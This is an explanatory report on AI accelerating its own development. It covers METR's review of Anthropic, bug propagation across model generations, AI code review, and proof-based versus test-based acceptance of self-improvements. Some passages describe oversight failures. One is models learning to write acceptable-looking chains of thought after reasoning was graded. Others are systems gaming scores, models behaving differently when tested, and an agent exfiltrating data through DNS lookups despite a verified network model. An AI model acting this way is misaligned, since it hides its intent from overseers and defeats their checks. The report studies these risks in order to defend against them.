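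Cotra notes that 12 is close to the tenfold uplift she calculates for a doubled pace, but both figures are uncertain. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. Cotra first estimated an uplift of 4 to 9, then raised it to ten because a laboratory that moves faster also exhausts the easier ideas faster. If the polls overstated the value of the extra work by 50%, as workers in METR's earlier survey may have done, they would imply an uplift of around 8, which would fit her calculation just as well.

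The timing is harder to explain. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the slope changed, but its 80 per cent figure is for October 2026. For both to be true, either AI's contribution replaced that of the other causes as they faded, or the pace kept rising during the year. The other causes could plausibly have faded. A burst of hiring, for example, stops raising the growth rate once the larger team has worked through the easier ideas. A straight line fitted to a year of scores cannot show which explanation is right, and only a pace that kept rising would suggest that the acceleration is reinforcing itself.

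### The evidence outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra adds that the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is causing most of the present acceleration. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

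METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and McCandlish says Anthropic gave it complete independence. But METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them.

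Readers must therefore judge METR's credibility as much as its argument. thezvi says METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If so, this counts in METR's favour, because people who change their minds after seeing confidential data deserve more trust than people who find what they expected. But a reader who thinks hiring or experiment compute caused most of the acceleration cannot test that view against METR's reasons for rejecting it.

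### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold for dramatic acceleration comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. The pace of AI progress must double, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the first condition if it either observes or expects the doubling.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report rated the risk from automated research and development as low, but with less confidence than before because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. When models pass all the tests, a company can no longer use the results to argue that the models are too weak to do much research, so its case for low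 risk depends more on the measured pace of progress.

METR read a private version of the same report, which, according to Brinsa, put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording matched the central estimate but omitted how close it was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was.

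METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

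Anthropic has since published figures for the speedup, giving at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports, and 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It said this in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Companies use an S-1 partly to list risks, so the wording may be more cautious than Anthropic's researchers would choose. But a company about to sell shares also has little reason to play down how fast its products are improving.

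Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the doubling threshold. The index alone isn't enough to tell, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2. The policy's baseline is also the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, so if the months before October 2025 were slow for Anthropic, the relevant ratio is below 1.9. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, METR's 80 per cent implies a pace of only about 1.7 from AI alone.

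The word "expects", however, makes the first condition easier to meet. Anthropic would meet it as soon as it expected progress to be twice as fast, even if its measurements still fell slightly short. A company with a central estimate just below 2 in August and stronger models in October would find it hard to justify expecting less. On these figures, Cotra's reading seems more natural than Anthropic's "imminently", but the margin is much smaller than the measurement error.

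McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks". It would also cover where the company stands against its policy, according to the statement in ETV Bharat.

### If the acceleration compounds

A lasting doubling of the pace would give Anthropic two ordinary years of progress every year. Cotra considers it a reasonable default that the speedup would keep growing, because better models will speed up researchers more, and faster researchers will then produce better models sooner. If researchers could already do a year's work in a month, they would later do it in even less time. Naively extrapolating this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year.

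She asks readers to take the tenfold uplift literally, as if each researcher thought, read and typed ten times as fast and lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. A researcher with ten assistants would get less than ten times as much done, because people have to coordinate.

Her own account also shows what could stop the compounding. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and computing power roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. At twice the pace, the laboratory uses up ideas faster, but its human workforce grows no faster than before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace, and if it stayed at ten, progress would gradually slow. Progress accelerates further only if each new model raises the uplift by more than enough to offset the added difficulty, a condition Burtsev expresses as a reproduction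 number above 1.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI progress itself is speeding up. Self-reported uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, which would be a good sign of compounding if the polls were reliable. METR also saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

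A bottleneck can also emerge after other parts of the work speed up. For example, a shortage of experiment compute hardly matters while researchers take two days to implement an idea, but it can become the main constraint once they take an hour. METR's search covered the limits visible in October 2026, and a laboratory working twice as fast might run into others within the year.

Mowshowitz finds the extrapolation credible. He puts the measured speedup several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast scenario about how AI might automate its own development. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, which uses different data: Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two methods give similar dates, which strengthens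 the evidence somewhat, but both rely on Anthropic's own measurements and extend a short trend a long way.

More sceptical readers accept much of the same evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the central finding significant but says it is unclear how well it applies to complex real-world work. Brinsa makes a similar point about research, where an experiment can give a clear answer and someone must still decide what to try next. Ball sees weak recursion here and almost no sign of strong recursion, which fits METR's finding that researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. But METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

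These readings differ mostly over what happens next, and the same method can test them. The 2027 models should lie above a line through the 2026 models if AI's contribution compounds, and below it if the doubling came from a few causes that are now running out.

### What laboratories could publish

Outsiders now have to guess at quantities that a laboratory could count. For example, Cunningham and colleagues had to assume that research effort triples each year when they estimated whether the loop sustains itself. Anthropic evidently keeps records of most of the relevant quantities, since it showed them to METR. The table lists the data that would help most.

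| Data | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Index scores for internal models, with the date staff first used each one | Whether the pace changed for good or jumped once, and how much the answer depends on the break date |
| Yearly growth in research staff and experiment compute | How much of the acceleration has nothing to do with AI, and how fast research effort has grown |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | How much progress a given increase in research effort buys |
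| Monthly spending on AI agents for research | Whether progress sped up when the use of agents did |
| Uplift by team, with the exact survey question | How much an index point adds to research productivity |
| Important contributions that AI made without human help | Whether people still perform a necessary step |

Together, the growth figures would give the return to research, the factor that varied most in the earlier calculation. With that return and a credible measure of uplift, one could check whether each index point now raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, as self-sustaining acceleration would require. Staff numbers and experiment compute would also show whether hiring could have supplied the labour in Cotra's calculation.

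Publishing the data would let others test METR's slope with different assumptions and see whether they still get 80 per cent. It would not remove all disagreement, since Anthropic's own researchers have the data and still disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

McCandlish's objection, that details would help other laboratories go faster, applies to some of these items much more than to others. A list of AI's most important contributions might well reveal valuable methods, but it is much harder to see what a rival could copy from the growth rate of Anthropic's research staff.

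Developers would also have to publish the data often. Anthropic's August risk report covered only the period up to July, and the company finished training three internal models between July and October. By the time outsiders read about the pace of progress, employees were already working with newer models.

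## Keeping bugs out of AI-written code

A faster development cycle gives a laboratory less time to find a mistake before the next model trains. In ordinary software, engineers can usually remove a fault by replacing the faulty code. In a self-improvement loop, the fault can pass into the next model, which then helps write the one after it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to fix because the laboratory has to retrain the model, and that the laboratory may not be able to detect the flaw at all.

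A successor model can inherit defects from its training code, its training data, or an evaluator, the test or scoring program that determines which behaviour or changes count as improvements. A faulty evaluator is especially harmful in a loop because it favours the wrong thing in every round until someone notices.

### A defect that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a minor defect of this kind. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. The problem got worse in later models, and OpenAI eventually traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward signal that favoured a playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

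The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Goblin mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, training spread the style beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and model-written answers then became training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

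OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

Goblins do little harm and are easy to search for. Suppose the reward had instead slightly favoured code that hides error messages, because such code looks tidier. The successor would write more of this code, and some of it would go into the next training program. Engineers would then see fewer signs of problems in that program.

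### Crashes and silent errors

Some bugs stop a training run, like the debugging flag that crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's jobs. That bug wasted time and computing power, but everyone could see that something was wrong, and a crashed job doesn't produce a faulty model.

A silent error lets the run finish but may make the model worse or make a measurement of the model unreliable. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made an error that could have made such a measurement unreliable, as it disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of the model's chains of thought to the reward function. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and researchers read it for signs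 of bad intentions. If reasoning that looks good earns a higher score, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it goes on to do.

The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in the training of Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process then. OpenAI made a similar mistake in training several of its models. After the models had been trained, it investigated whether the mistake had made their reasoning less useful for monitoring, and found some reassuring evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

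The usual measurements often miss silent errors. Engineers track a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, and the size of the corrections that training makes. *TTrace* (2025) describes a buggy program for which both measurements stayed close to those of a correct program for many steps. It presents a tool that compares the two programs in much finer detail before the real training starts. This comparison is still difficult because ordinary rounding errors can look like the effects of a bug.

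TrainCheck, a research tool, records what happens inside training programs that are known to work, infers rules that always hold in them, and checks whether new runs break those rules. One such rule might be that chips holding copies of the same weights still hold identical values after each update. According to *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a different set of checks to run before training, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one iteration of training.

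That result is impressive, but it depends on having a sound program to learn from. Rules of this kind also wouldn't have caught the goblins, because the training code worked as written and the fault was in what it rewarded. Other errors come from software underneath the code that engineers or agents write. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) studies silent bugs in one such layer, the compiler that prepares a model's code for the chips. Even if a reviewer read every line of a proposed change and found nothing wrong, the compiler could still make it compute the wrong result.

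### From specification to rollback

A laboratory can stop a defect at several points, from the first description of a change to its removal after release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how three faulty changes got past most of these defences in the spring of 2026. When users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, was getting worse, Anthropic traced the complaints to these changes.

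| Change | Problem | Days until Anthropic undid or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort to reduce delays | Users preferred better answers to faster ones | 34 |
| Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | The code cleared it on every later turn instead of once | 15 |
| Limit the length of Claude's messages | Coding quality fell | 4 |

The first defence is the *specification*, a statement of what a change should do. Only the second of these three changes departed from its specification. The other two did what their designers intended, but what they intended was wrong. Reviewers who only compared the code with its specification would have approved both, and a mathematical proof that the code met its specification would not have exposed either mistake.

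*Automated tests* run the software on cases chosen in advance. The clearing bug passed the tests of individual parts and of the whole product. It appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, a case that is easy to leave out of a test suite. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

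*AI review* comes next. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. After studying past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, Anthropic reports that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. That would have been a substantial gain, since those bugs had passed the existing checks.

The figure is a limited guide to the self-improvement loop. It covers only bugs that caused visible incidents in a product, so the sample excludes silent errors in training code. Anthropic also attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result mainly tests how well AI reviews people's work. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, each of which someone has to investigate.

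*Human review* used to be the main safeguard before a merge. Several people and several automated reviewers examined the clearing change and missed the bug. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so more of it would slow the company down.

In a *staged release*, a company gives a change to a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable, along with soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before the next stage. Staged release works only if the first users run the same software as everyone else. Many Anthropic employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the clearing bug in most command-line sessions. A laboratory can similarly test training code on a small model first, but this will miss faults that appear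 only at full scale.

*Monitoring* is meant to catch the remaining bugs. The complaints began in early March, but Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the clearing bug alone.

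The last defence, *rollback*, restores the earlier version. It works well for an instruction like the length limit, which Anthropic could remove. A training run is harder to roll back, because the laboratory has to return to a copy of the model from before the fault and repeat all the computation since. If the fault was there from the start, the laboratory loses the whole run. An instruction that suppresses the symptoms, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, takes far less computation but leaves the fault in the model.

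### When output doubles and reverts stay flat

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed data from outside the AI laboratories on what happens to review as AI writes more code. The study followed 802 developers at a company that sells business software from January 2024 to April 2026. The company placed no limit on spending on AI coding tools, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

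The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were also writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
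| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI. Some laboratories may not have gone this far. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 per cent of pull requests there had little human interaction. People may still not have read the rest closely.

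The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly even though human review had declined. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after one of their AI-written changes merged. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because engineers would have had to revert many changes if a lot of the code had been obviously broken.

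A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about defects that nobody has noticed, because someone has to find a fault and trace it to a particular change before they can revert it. Anthropic's clearing bug took 15 days from release to repair, so the repair would have fallen outside even the longer window. Engineers also often fix a fault with new code instead of undoing the old. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the company studied, faster than pull requests in general, but the study could not distinguish fixes for old faults from fixes for new ones.

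Fast growth in the number of changes can also make the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose engineers revert two of every 100 changes, always a month after merging them. If the number of changes jumps from 100 to 200 a month, the two reverts in the first month of faster work are 1 per cent of that month's changes instead of 2, although the code is no better. He and colleagues mention this effect and note that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often. Even at a constant rate, more changes mean more reverts.

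### Five times as many escaped defects

Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code shows how much difference volume can make. Suppose that engineers used to merge 1,000 changes a quarter, and that 2 per cent contained a defect that got past every check, giving 20 escaped defects. Eight times as many changes at the same rate would give 160. If the laboratory adds an AI reviewer that catches a third of these, about 107 still escape, 5.3 times as many as before:

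8 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 5.3

The new reviewer would have to catch seven eighths of the defects, instead of a third, to bring the number back to 20. A reviewer that catches a third can offset only a 1.5-fold increase in changes. The company studied by He and colleagues exceeded that increase when output per developer doubled.

The example assumes that eight times as many lines means eight times as many changes, which may be too pessimistic if AI uses more lines for the same job. It also assumes that the defect rate stays the same. This has some support, because Anthropic reports that many of its staff, though not all, consider Claude's code about as good as human code. But the rate could rise if people review less. If human review catches half the defects in the changes it covers, a drop in coverage from 89 to 68 per cent lets about a fifth more defects escape, which raises the example's figure of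 5.3 to 6.3.

For a product with many separate features, it is reasonable to care more about defects per change than about the total, since eight times as much code also brings more benefits. The total matters in a training run because the run depends on a great deal of shared code at once. If each escaped defect independently had a 1 per cent chance of silently damaging the next model, 20 defects would give an 18 per cent chance of damage and 107 would give 66 per cent.

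### Whether AI can review AI

People can't read eight times as much code with the same care, so AI has to do much of the extra review. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who says staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read the first one's code. He thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

The main difficulty with having a model review AI-written code is that the author and reviewer may make the same mistakes. If a model misreads an instruction when writing code, a copy of that model may well misread it the same way when checking the code. Training can also give both the same wrong belief about how a library works. The reviewer's approval then makes people more confident in the code, though it is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

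In the earlier example, five AI reviewers that each catch a third of the defects would cut the 160 defects to about 21 if their misses were unrelated. If all five missed the same defects, 107 would remain, the same as with one reviewer. Real reviewers presumably fall in between, so a laboratory that assumes they are independent will think its code is much safer than it is.

After the clearing bug, Anthropic gave the faulty pull requests to two models, along with the other code needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that one model can catch a bug that another misses, even when both come from the same company. But this was a single bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. Anthropic also doesn't say whether AI wrote the faulty code, so the test doesn't show that a reviewing model misses the same bugs as the model that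 wrote the code.

A laboratory can make shared errors less likely by having another company's model review the code. But the two models may have been trained on much of the same public code and learned the same bad practices from it. A model trained on its predecessor's answers may be especially poor at catching that predecessor's errors, as the goblin example suggests.

A test fails when the program gives the wrong output, however convincing the code looks. Tests are less reliable if the model that wrote the code also wrote them, since both may rest on the same misreading of the specification. It is therefore safer for a person or an unrelated model to write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code.

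Laboratories could also measure how much their AI reviewers' blind spots overlap. *torchtest2* evaluates testing tools by planting silent bugs in healthy models and recording which tools detect them. A laboratory could test its reviewers the same way. If two of them miss mostly the same planted bugs, the second adds little. Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, so good results would be less informative than bad ones.

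People can check the AI reviewers without relying on another model by reading a small random share of the merged changes. They will miss most individual defects, but they can estimate how many the reviewers let through. Bodkin and colleagues propose a related check on whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, sometimes at random, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on that research. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

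These audits are still only a proposal, and code that a team fully understands can still contain a bug. But they do address the risk that reviewers lose the skills that human sampling depends on. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. If laboratory staff lose those skills too, they will also miss bugs in the code they sample.

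He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can merge without human review. In a self-improvement loop, a sensible basis for that decision is whether later models could inherit the effects of a bug. Someone can fix a bug in an internal dashboard the following week, but a few lines in an evaluator or a data filter can affect every later model, so they deserve careful human review even when several AI reviewers have approved them.

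## Accepting a change by proof or by experiment

If people review only the most important changes, a laboratory needs a rule for accepting the rest. The strictest rule is to accept a change only after proving that it is an improvement. Such a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but very few useful changes to an AI system have one. Laboratories usually try the change, measure the result and keep the change if the score goes up. They can test almost any change this way, but the test covers only the cases they ran, and the system may find a way to raise the score without getting better.

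### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the first rule in full. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world as well as it can, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the reward for each outcome. The machine's utility, u, is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

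u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step and E is the expected value. The search continues until it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. The machine then switches to the new program.

Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left, each task takes ten steps, and each completed task earns one unit of reward. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps to install and would cut each task to five steps. Without the rewrite the machine earns 100,000 units, and with it 199,800. If all these numbers follow from the axioms, the proof that the rewrite is better is short.

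"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. A valid proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the axioms. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The machine also has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time before proving many others. Schmidhuber's reply, that people can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, is unconvincing because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes based on tests.

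### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no procedure can always determine whether a program prints 0 for every input. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program Q finishes, because a second program that runs Q silently and then prints 0 will print 0 for every input exactly when Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether any given program finishes.

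The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a one-line program doubles its input. A self-improving system doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can discard any change it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber adds that a proof only has to show which of two options is better, without calculating the exact utility of either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to install, the machine may easily prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

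Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't show that a given AI system can't be verified. Programmers who want proofs therefore have to write code with proof in mind.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces a different difficulty when it builds a successor that also relies on them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent can trust successors that share its axioms if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

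Suppose a system acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms, T, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The original system can't check the successor's proofs one by one, since the successor will face situations that haven't come up yet. The original system therefore needs a general guarantee that every statement T proves is true.

Löb's theorem limits such guarantees. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can prove P. If T could give this guarantee for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

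The original can still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to use weaker axioms than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Schmidhuber says that any proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. The Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt that a machine could often find such a proof when the new version will also act on proofs.

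The obstacle limits formal trust in a successor. A laboratory can still improve its AI by accepting successors that do well in tests, which requires no formal guarantee. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* also suggests avoiding the obstacle by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI beneath it becomes very capable. A fixed top level might make it easier to argue that the AI will end up with desirable properties.

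### No definition of "better"

Even without the limits of logic, accepting a change to a neural network by proof would be difficult, because a proof needs a written statement of what to prove. For a program that sorts a list, the statement is simply that the output contains the same items in the right order. Nobody has written such a statement for "more capable" or "well behaved".

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the agent's tasks. Even a tool that seems bound to help may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup.

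If a laboratory defines "better" as a higher score on SWE-bench, it can run the benchmark instead of proving that a change is an improvement, but the score is little evidence of how well the system does other work. Researchers may eventually write better specifications, but the limits set by Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem will remain.

### What formal verification can do today

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. A separate program usually checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, including research that later projects could reuse.

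Researchers have also proved limited properties of neural networks. In 2017 a group at Stanford studied networks of only 300 artificial neurons each that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. It proved that most of them would never give the all-clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. Later tools handle larger networks but still prove only narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to one particular photograph won't change the label a network gives it. No one can prove that a large language model will not mislead its users, or anything comparable.

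In a self-improvement loop, formal verification suits small parts with a clearly defined function. A laboratory might verify that its data loader sends each example to exactly one chip, or that a filter removes every file on a list. Such a proof would rule out a silent error in that part, provided the specification is right and the layers underneath behave as the proof assumes. AI could make these proofs much easier to write, and the proof checker would catch mistakes in them.

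*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a way to extend this to some of what a network has learned. Researchers would distil a learned method into ordinary code and verify the code. The paper gives the analogy of a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother. Much of what makes a language model useful probably can't be written down either.

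### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want this kind of assurance for whole AI systems. Their proposal combines three components:

- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

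The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. A reliable upper limit on the probability of harm would also count.

Suppose a laboratory wants to guarantee that a coding agent can't send data out of its computing cluster. The specification forbids outgoing data, the world model describes the network, and the verifier proves that no sequence of actions gets data out of the modelled network. If the world model omits the lookups that turn website names into addresses, the agent could still send data out by hiding it in those lookups, even though the proof is valid.

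Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give high confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. They think developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

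The main objection is that an accurate world model is often unavailable. Engineers can describe a cluster's network accurately because they designed it, but much of the harm people worry about would come through human behaviour, biology or the economy, which have no accurate mathematical description. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as harm are hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once and a cautious world model that overestimates the possible effects. But a world model that allowed for everything a person might do after reading an email would probably prevent the AI from ever sending one.

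To make the world model easier to obtain, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn it from experience and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents would keep measuring how far the model departs from reality and correct the model. This would answer part of the objection, but the guarantee would again depend on experiments, because the measurements come from experience.

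The Singapore Consensus notes that guarantees can cover only some parts of a system. Partial guarantees seem the most practical kind for a self-improvement loop. A laboratory could prove limits on what a new version can do, and run experiments to find out whether it is better.

### Propose, run, score, keep

Even the Gödel machine relies on observation in places. It can read part of its own memory and treat the contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Practical systems that improve software rely almost entirely on observation. A model proposes a change, a program runs it, an evaluator scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

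The table compares four systems that work this way. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran the experiments on nanochat, his code for training a small language model. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the company Weco AI built AIDE².

| System | What it could change | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The program that solves a given problem | The problem, a starting program and the evaluator |
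| nanochat experiments | The training code of a small model | The measure of success and a few minutes of training per trial |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | The underlying model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which version to modify |
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The underlying models, the tasks, the budget and the agent that proposed changes |

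### AlphaEvolve and nanochat

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, scores the results. Only correct, high-scoring programs join the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The system also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

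Writing the evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and scoring, because they noticed hidden constraints only when they saw AlphaEvolve's early results. The experts stayed in the loop even though they didn't write the solutions.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, according to the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chips. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, reports that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

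AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so shortening Gemini's training creates a feedback loop, but a weak one. On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency amounts to less than a tenth of an index point. A shorter training run makes AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements only if Google uses the saved time to train a stronger Gemini.

In Karpathy's experiments, an agent changed the training code, trained a model for a few minutes and kept the change only if the model's prediction error fell. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that transferred. These changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

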